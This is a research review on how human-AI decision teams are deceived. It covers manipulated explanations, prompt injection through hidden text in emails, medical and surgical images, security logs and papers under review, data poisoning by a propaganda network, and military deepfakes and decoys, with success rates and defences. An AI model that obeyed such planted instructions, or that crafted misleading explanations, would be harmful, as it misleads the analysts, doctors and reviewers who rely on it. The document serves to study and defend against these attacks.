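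| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer is correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more than half of the wrong ones, so most of the missed errors had nothing to do with persuasion. A one-sided explanation raised that share by about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group. The explanation had a larger effect on correct answers, which people accepted much more often.

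Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and was 43.9% among those who saw the one-sided one. These figures contradict their claim that explanations increased false trust. The one-sided explanations made people accept more answers overall, but their effect on wrong answers was small. The experiment had no attacker who could choose the most convincing explanations or save them for questions where people were unsure.

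People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. Similarly, in an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong.

### Explanations designed from a model of the user

In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that altering a conventional prediction model's explanations by hand, for example by hiding sensitive features, could mislead people into trusting the model. Li and Yin automated the process in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024).

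The participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year or whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether texts were politically biased or toxic. An AI recommended an answer and explained it with a score for each feature of the case, such as a person's age or occupation. A positive score counted towards one answer and a negative score towards the other.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from 42 to 80 people for each task. They used these to train a small neural network that predicted what a person would decide from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right between 65% and 79% of the time. A program then searched for the explanation most likely to produce the decision an attacker wanted:

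e* = argminₑ L(H(x, m, e), t), where Σᵢ eᵢ must have the same sign as m

Here x is the case, m is the AI's recommendation, e is the list of scores and t is the target decision. H is the network's prediction of what the person will decide, and L measures how far that prediction is from the target. The condition on the sum means the scores must still support the AI's recommendation overall.

Suppose the AI predicts a high income for a woman, with scores of +0.3 for education, +0.2 for occupation and +0.1 for working hours. An attacker who wants the user to reject that prediction could change the scores to −0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. Their total is still positive, but the prediction now appears to depend entirely on her working hours.

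In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make people's decisions unfair. It pushed them, for example, to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin compared the groups' rates of false positives and false negatives. The manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap in false positive rates in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negative rates in the political bias task. The result for toxicity was only marginally significant.

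Everyone received the same AI recommendations for the same cases, so these differences came from the explanations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an explanation does by itself than Fan and colleagues' experiment. It also measured decisions, and participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. The attack shifted decisions across many cases, but the experiment did not test whether it could make a particular person accept a particular falsehood.

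Participants rarely noticed anything wrong. They rated the manipulated explanations as useful and as transparent as the ordinary ones. The only clear sign of suspicion was in the toxicity task, where they trusted the AI less than people who saw explanations from LIME, a standard method. Comparing the scores with the AI's recommendations would not have exposed the attack either, because the manipulated scores' totals matched the recommendations about as closely as LIME's did.

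Li and Yin also used the method to help people. They estimated the best decision for each case by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone, then adjusted the explanations to encourage that decision. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Users again noticed no difference. People's approval of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has manipulated it, or why.

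The attacker in this scenario doesn't need access to the AI model, but does need records of how people responded to the model's earlier advice. An intelligence agency's log of which outputs analysts accepted could serve this purpose. Li and Yin recommend protecting such data.

### Ordinary explanations and citations

Several recent studies measured how explanations affect decisions when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people use GPT-4o's predictions to decide whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

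People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, slowed people down but didn't increase reliance further. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that a neutral tone works better than an emotional one. An adversarial explanation may therefore look like any other competent analysis, in which case a filter for manipulative language would miss it.

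Citations may be especially dangerous because they make an answer look checkable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources. They judged whether each passage supported the answer before making a final choice. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

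| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Outcome | No citation seemed to support the model | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Adopted the correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Correct | Wrong | Kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians usually resisted wrong advice when the citations looked irrelevant, but most gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to establish the answer. An attacker who can plant documents in a database could exploit this by adding passages on the right subject, so that the false answer comes with a source the analyst can open and read.

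The last row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not choose which physicians would find a citation convincing. A physician who was already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in one. The table therefore does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the sources were random.

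Explanations can also help people find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's predictions. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, more than any other group.

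The difference may arise because readers can check some explanations more easily than others. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument. Fan and colleagues' participants were likewise better at telling wrong answers from correct ones in mathematics and logic than in medicine or business. An explanation of why a vehicle is a missile launcher is more like the medical questions, because the analyst may not be able to see the facts that would disprove it.

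## Demonstrations and campaigns against AI assistants in use

In the experiments on advice and explanations, the researchers gave the attacker control of what the AI wrote. An outsider can gain some of that control over a real assistant by placing text where the assistant will read it, such as the hidden instructions used in indirect prompt injection. These can be written in white letters on a white page, which a person can't see but a language model still receives.

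If the assistant follows the attacker's instructions, the attacker's message appears in the summary in the assistant's usual style and without the sender's name. Someone who would ignore a stranger's claim may accept it from software their employer approved. They are also unlikely to check the original, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the whole document.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on commercial products and models, and some people have tried them for their own benefit. Nearly all the tests measure only the assistant's output. So a 90% success rate means the output changed in 90% of attempts, but a trained analyst might still have rejected some of those outputs.

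### A false warning in an email summary

In July 2025, 0din, Mozilla's programme for reporting AI security flaws, published an attack on Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for email and documents. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) explains that a sender can hide an instruction in an email by setting the font size to zero or matching the text colour to the background. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini reads the email's underlying code and adds the attacker's message to the end of the summary. In the demonstration, the message warned that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call.

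The hidden text claimed administrator authority, which Figueroa believes led Gemini to give it priority. The email needed no links or attachments, so a spam filter had little to detect. The recipient might not notice the deception even after comparing the summary with the email. The visible email doesn't mention a password, but someone who thinks the warning came from Google wouldn't expect the email to mention one.

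Figueroa recommends stripping invisible text before the model reads an email, scanning summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language, and letting users see why the assistant added a line. Figueroa gives no success rate, and nobody tested how many recipients would have called the number. Google had published protections after similar attacks in 2024, but they did not stop this one. Google was already strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025).

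### Hidden instructions in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked four vision-language models to describe each of a set of images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers. The set included liver scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides.

The researchers instructed the model to report that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. In some versions the writing was tiny or almost the same shade as its background. They ran 594 attacks in total.

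| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint writing misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as well as large, clear writing did. Instructions that were harder for people to see were less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers when the writing was faint and 69% when it was easy to see.

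Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, and combining the two. None worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy was a poor check because it read the same image and hidden instruction as the first, so their mistakes were not independent.

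No doctors took part, and a specialist who looked at these images would probably have seen the cancers. The attack would be more dangerous if a hospital used the model to decide which scans a specialist reads first.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested mostly newer models on 100 surgical video clips. The tasks included finding polyps, spotting bleeding and checking whether surgeons had left a sponge or needle behind.

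| Model | Accuracy without an attack | False text in the prompt | False text on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

A surgeon would notice a large false caption on the screen, so Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as ordinary device information. On ten clips that showed bleeding, the disguised text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 100% to 93%. For o4-mini-high, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the obvious caption. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers sometimes included a warning about odd text in the video, which could alert the surgical team.

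Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The obvious caption made these assessments less accurate too. Only about a third of o4-mini-high's assessments of flow and quantity were correct. A surgeon who asked the model for its reasons could therefore receive a false description of the bleeding that supported the false verdict, and so an adversarial explanation that the attacker did not have to write.

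All eight models in these two studies are old by late-2026 standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the rates for current models may be lower.

### Crafted entries in security logs

Security teams monitor logs, which are records of activity on their organisation's network, and many now use a language model to sort them. Intruders write part of these logs, because a web server records text that visitors choose, including the address they request, the browser name they report and any username they try. One request can therefore contain both an attempted break-in and an instruction telling the model to overlook it.

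Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini with artificial logs. Each test had 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones, and the model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The researchers added one of four kinds of text to the malicious entries:

- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim that a security administrator had approved the entry
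- imitation formatting that made the log appear to end with a verdict of "harmless"
- a command disguised as encoded data

The disguised command never worked, and the direct command never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. The table shows how often the other two succeeded. A summary that leaves out the intrusion or plays it down counts as a success.

| Added text and task | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and a phrase filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
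|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitation formatting, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitation formatting, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitation formatting, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The experiment did not test malicious entries without added text, but the disguised command is a rough substitute. The model caught every intrusion that came with that command, so the other added text probably caused the failures in the table.

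Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defence, which limited the model to a fixed set of answers, reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes the two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. An intruder who knew which kind worked best would still succeed 33% of the time in classification, 38% in summaries and 20% in recommendations.

Summaries were the most vulnerable output, and they also replace an analyst's own reading. In one example, the model described an unmistakable attempt to break into a database as routine traffic. Pandey and Bhujang warn that software searching for an explicit verdict of "benign" would miss nearly all such summaries. Their own example contains the word "benign", so it isn't clear how they counted explicit verdicts.

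The added text is visible in the raw log, unlike the hidden text in an email. An analyst who opened the entry might well recognise the text as further evidence of an attack, but the assistant's output influences which entries the analyst opens. Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing where each piece of text came from, making the model cite the fields that support a verdict of "harmless", and treating its output on serious alerts as advice.

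The experiment covered one small, older model and no human analysts. Its results also show how quickly such findings can become outdated. A simulator the researchers had built from earlier research predicted that the direct command would succeed 92% of the time in classification without a defence, but the actual rate was zero.

### Instructions to reviewers in scientific papers

People have already used hidden instructions for their own benefit in scientific publishing. Some peer reviewers for journals and conferences give the manuscripts they review to a language model. According to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025), the news outlet Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to such models.

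Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. A review based on that outline would be harder to recognise as manipulated because it would still contain some criticism.

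Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin points out that a trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used AI, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. The count of 18 papers is probably too low, since authors could remove the text before making a paper public.

It is unknown whether any of these papers received a better review. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports that Nature noted it was unclear how often AI reviewers act on such instructions. In Lin's test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

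Controlled tests found large effects on several models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) added instructions to papers that AI reviewers had originally scored below 8. Gemini-3-Flash then raised its score for 76% of the papers and gave 71% of them at least an 8. GPT-4o-mini, which had resisted direct commands in the security logs, raised its score for 68%. The wording of the instruction mattered most, and repeating it did not consistently strengthen the effect.

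In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A model that read these instructions would subtly change the review, as ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains. *AI's latest casualty* reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used a model for more than half of their reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules as reviewers, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

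This is unusually good evidence about the human member of the team, because hundreds of machine learning specialists submitted reviews that hidden text had altered, apparently without noticing the changes. However, the changes were meant to be inconspicuous and did not affect the verdict. A reviewer who missed an odd phrase might still have noticed praise for a bad paper. ICML also acknowledges that the method is easy to evade, and the 506 would not include reviewers who found and removed the telltale wording.

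Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raised scores by having a language model rewrite each paper once. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions, but this kind of rewriting breaks no current conference rule, and a filter for invisible text would not detect it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised scores by 0.45 points on average.

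### Portal Kombat

Portal Kombat, also called the Pravda network, is a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and linked it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

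NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the network's intended audience is AI systems. If so, this is data poisoning without hidden instructions, and it works by making a false claim appear to come from many separate sources.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its researchers asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. NewsGuard still counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning.

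These figures do not show that the network caused the errors. Only 56 of the 450 responses linked to its false stories, and the claims also appeared elsewhere. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in a follow-up test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sites. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, takes this as proof of how widely the stories had spread, but it could equally mean that the chatbots would have found the claims without Portal Kombat. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it offers AI companies a product to counter such claims.

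Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's conclusion. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Only four used its articles to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 responses to these cited the network. All 34 citations came from the ten questions on narrower claims. They argue that if the network were deliberately targeting these gaps, it would concentrate on obscure stories instead of republishing everything.

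They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. Their own study was small, and its averages don't show how much the products differed. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network, Grok cited it six times, and Microsoft's Copilot accounted for the other 28 citations, which appeared in 27% of its responses.

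Sadeghi agrees that gaps in coverage matter but argues that propagandists exploit them on purpose. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. The Danish military denied that he existed, but several chatbots repeated the story. An invented event has no reliable coverage at first, so a propagandist can create a data void as well as fill one. Both explanations can be true, and a network that republishes everything will fill some gaps without aiming at them.

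Later tests gave very different results, largely because they asked different kinds of questions:

- **Recent news:** For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.
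- **One propaganda outlet:** The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6% supported or amplified the claims, according to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that another 31% used them without mentioning their origin.
- **Data voids:** Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics that Russian sites covered and mainstream media did not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, which is roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers.

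The results on data voids may be the most relevant to intelligence work, because analysts often ask about small places and obscure organisations. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered eight times, sometimes stating the capture as fact and sometimes finding no evidence for it. An analyst who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

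Whether a chatbot confirms a false story can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* describes a test in which journalists asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flight school. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not change an AI assistant's answers. When Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, its search returned those sites for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. Claude still agreed with the false claim about as often as before, although 34 answers are too few to detect a modest improvement.

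In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci, a former CIA officer, recommends borrowing a method from intelligence work and checking one chatbot's answers against another's. This can expose an error that only one model makes, but Alyukov and colleagues found that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions. If both chatbots rely on the same few pages, their agreement adds little evidence, and the analyst still has to find out where the claim originated.

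## Military exercises and field reports

Most tests of commercial assistants measured only the assistant's output, and nobody had to act on it. A military exercise can include the people who read the output and give the orders. Armed forces publish little about such exercises or about deception in war, so the public evidence consists mainly of a company's blog post, one news investigation, and accounts by soldiers and officers who used deception themselves.

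### The NATO deepfake experiment

In late 2025, experienced military planners in a NATO experiment reportedly ordered an attack because of a fake news video. The only first-hand account is Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Rauschenbach heads the public-sector business at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. The company made the fakes for NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops new ways of fighting, and for the alliance's communications and information agency, NCIA.

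The planners worked on a fictional crisis. They had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. They also had what Rauschenbach calls "good AI" (reliable analytical tools) and "bad AI" (adversarial analytical tools and deepfakes). According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated video and ordered military action against the fictional region.

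This design comes close to dual-layer deception, because the adversary supplied both corrupt software and a false video. However, Rauschenbach does not describe what output the planners got from the adversarial tools, and attributes their decision to the video. The tools may have supported the video's story, which would have given the planners two false sources that agreed. If the tools had no effect, the experiment showed only that a video can deceive people.

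Rauschenbach also does not say how many planners took part or how many of them wanted to attack. It is unclear whether they decided alone or as a group, how much time they had, and whether anyone had warned them about fakes. Rauschenbach mentions no comparison group that saw the same reports without the video. Some planners might have ordered action without it, since players in a war game expect something to happen and nobody dies if they are wrong. If the video appeared after the reports, they may also have taken it for newer information.

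The account concludes that deepfakes combined with time pressure lead to poor decisions, but the organisers would have needed another group with more time to show this. It also calls for automated deepfake detection at every level of command. The planners apparently had no detector, so we can't know from the experiment whether one would have changed their decision.

NATO has published much less. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists an experiment, "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", in which three companies and eight supporting experts examined how AI influences operators and commanders. This is probably the same project at an earlier stage, but the announcement names no company and gives no result. The project's final event took place in Istanbul in October 2025. Neither NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in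 SHINE Event* (2025) nor NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) mentions deepfakes. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) gives four examples of the programme's achievements but does not include the deepfake experiment, although cognitive warfare is on the list of topics for 2026.

Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds that experienced planners are no better at detecting deepfakes than anyone else. Rauschenbach mentions no participants other than planners, so the experiment doesn't support that comparison. At most, it suggests that some experienced planners acted on a fake video even though they had accurate reports.

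### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report warned commanders across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The warning was false, and an AI chatbot had produced it. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

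Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, obtained intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess the intelligence. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

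The military prepared an operation to intercept the ship. Shortly before it was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found out about the chatbot and stopped the operation. CNN relied on anonymous sources, and some details had more sources than others.

| Detail | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
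| Military aircraft were already in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | 1 |

The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer looks provisional, but Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report format as reliable. Commanders accepted this report as they would any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A notice like the one the NGA puts on its machine-made products would at least have shown them how the analyst reached the conclusion.

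Several people handled the false claim before anyone caught it, but they may not each have checked it. A commander who receives a finished report can reasonably assume that the analyst has compared it with the evidence. The analyst may have assumed that a chatbot with access to classified intercepts had found something in them. Human review eventually stopped the operation, but CNN's sources do not explain what prompted the review, so it could have been a routine check or luck. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single standard for checking information from AI.

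No source alleges that anyone planted false information, so the incident is evidence of how an error can travel through a human-machine team, not of an attack. But an adversary could use the same route, because the chatbot drew partly on open sources, where anyone can publish. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the case to illustrate the risk of combining open-source material with military intelligence. A 2026 Atlantic Council analysis warns that as military AI becomes more complex, foreign interference is hard to distinguish from a system failure.

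All the other articles depend on CNN's reporting. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Homeland Security News Wire writes that the supposed nuclear parts were bound for Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

### A false radio call at Pokrovsk

Soldiers can also deceive an enemy using only a radio. On the night of 5 January 2025, Ukrainian forces near the city of Pokrovsk were due to occupy a trench at Kotlyne the next day, but were unsure whether their own side or the Russians held it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio. In a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a writer who served in the Ukrainian command post describes pretending over the radio to be in the trench and calling for help.

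Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. They began searching the trench, so the Ukrainians knew the Russians held it. In later fighting, the Ukrainians pretended to hold some positions while evacuating survivors from others.

The Russians checked a report before acting on it further, as a careful analyst should, but the check revealed their position. A deceiver can therefore learn from how the enemy verifies a false report, even if the enemy then rejects it.

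This is one participant's account, and the writer infers from the timing that the call caused the search. It describes people deceiving people, and the writer says that the effect of such methods on automated classifiers is a proposal, not an observed result. The writer founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal.

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a similar trick that Ukrainian forces used before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. The Ukrainians then attacked elsewhere with dozens of armed or mine-clearing ground robots and took a section of trench without sending any soldiers across the line. The Russians had never faced an attack like this, so the robots may have surprised them enough for it to succeed even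 without the recordings.

### Decoys for the classifier and the commander

Ryan and Singer write that military deception targets the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. US doctrine focuses on the mind, with the enemy commander as the target and the enemy's sensors as a way to feed that commander a false story. The War on the Rocks writer argues that doctrine should also treat the automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as a target.

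Deceiving a classifier requires different false evidence from deceiving a commander. Suppose an army wants its enemy to expect an attack across a northern bridge. It puts inflatable tanks near the bridge, with heaters to imitate warm engines and transmitters to imitate a tank unit's radio traffic. These signatures are meant to deceive the enemy's classifier, which reports a tank company if the measurements resemble those in its training data.

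The enemy commander will want to know why the tanks are there, so the army repairs the road to the bridge, sends fuel trucks along it, and lets the enemy overhear calls about a crossing. If the commander already expects an attack in the north, the army needs less evidence to support the false story. The classifier's report also serves as confirmation.

Deceiving only the software or only the commander may not be enough. If the software filters out the inflatable tanks, the commander may never hear about them. If it reports a tank company on an island with no bridge or harbour, the commander will probably suspect the software. The evidence meant for each can also conflict. A dummy that looks right to a person may look too cold on a thermal camera, and a pattern that fools software may look strange to anyone who opens the image.

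Russia's decoy drones are the clearest current example of decoys built to fool sensors. Gerbera drones are made of foam and Parodiya drones of wood, but both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make them resemble an armed Shahed attack drone. According to media reports cited in War on the Rocks, decoys made up half of the swarms Russia launched at Ukraine. Defenders have to shoot at them or risk letting an armed drone through.

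Whether this pays depends on what each side spends. The article gives these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya decoy | Under $10,000 |
| Western surface-to-air interceptor | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
| Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |
| High-end inflatable decoy of an armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Javelin anti-tank missile (2021) | $216,717 |
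| Small attack drone with a thermal camera (2024) | About $2,500 |
| Mass-produced small attack drone, without explosives or a special sensor | $400 |

If a $10,000 inflatable vehicle attracts a Javelin, the attacker spends about 22 times as much as the deceiver. If it attracts a $400 drone, the deceiver spends 25 times as much as the attacker, not counting the drone's explosives. A decoy meant to use up such drones would have to cost a fraction of $400, and the writer knows of no documented use of one that cheap. An expensive decoy can still be worthwhile if it draws fire away from a real vehicle or makes the enemy defend the wrong place.

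Large numbers of decoys can overload the enemy's classifiers and analysts without making them believe anything in particular, much like denial of decision. Ryan and Singer call deception that increases the enemy's uncertainty "A-type", and deception that makes a wrong explanation more attractive "M-type". The northern bridge is an M-type deception. The War on the Rocks writer considers M-type deception more consequential and links it to the Soviet and Russian idea of reflexive control, in which the deceiver feeds opponents information that leads them to reason their way to the decision the deceiver wants.

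Outsiders cannot see what military classifiers decide, so it is hard to know how well decoys work against them. The writer expects a new signature to work only briefly, until the enemy confirms some examples and retrains its software. A classifier retrained to dismiss imitation tanks may also dismiss a real tank disguised as an imitation.

An adversary could also shape what the software treats as normal. In a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Simpson imagines a system that treats a sudden rise in daily transport flights as a sign of attack. An air force that knew the threshold could keep its flights just below it. If the system learns continuously, the air force could increase its flights slowly until the system treated the higher number as normal. Simpson thinks this could make the software easier to exploit than a human. The commander would see no warning to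 question.

Simpson's main aim, however, is to make enemy commanders distrust their own AI, and he suggests that one successful deception might damage that trust permanently. Experiments on trust give this only limited support, because they show that people rely less on an AI after they see it fail, but no study followed commanders over months. Simpson proposes these methods but reports no tests of them.

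Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian attack in September 2026, reportedly combined false signatures with a false story. A special unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps set out to create a misleading picture of the battlefield, and the corps retook the settlement of Nove. The corps commander, Andriy Biletsky, called deception a key factor in the success. The corps had also struck Russian drone teams and electronic warfare systems, and its deputy commander said its jammers and direction finders had helped suppress about 20,000 drones. The winning side made these claims within weeks of the battle, and we can't separate the effect of the deception from that of the strikes and jamming.

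### Whether more sensors make deception harder

Satellites, drones and ship-tracking signals make military forces harder to hide, and AI can search the data faster than people. The Chinese company MizarVision claims to have located US weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war and to have exposed the refuelling patterns of American aircraft carrier groups, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also claims to have tracked the US build-up months before the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The company does not disclose its data sources, and its website is advertising, so these claims may be exaggerated. Such tracking is plausible, however, because aircraft and ships broadcast their positions and companies sell satellite images to anyone who can pay.

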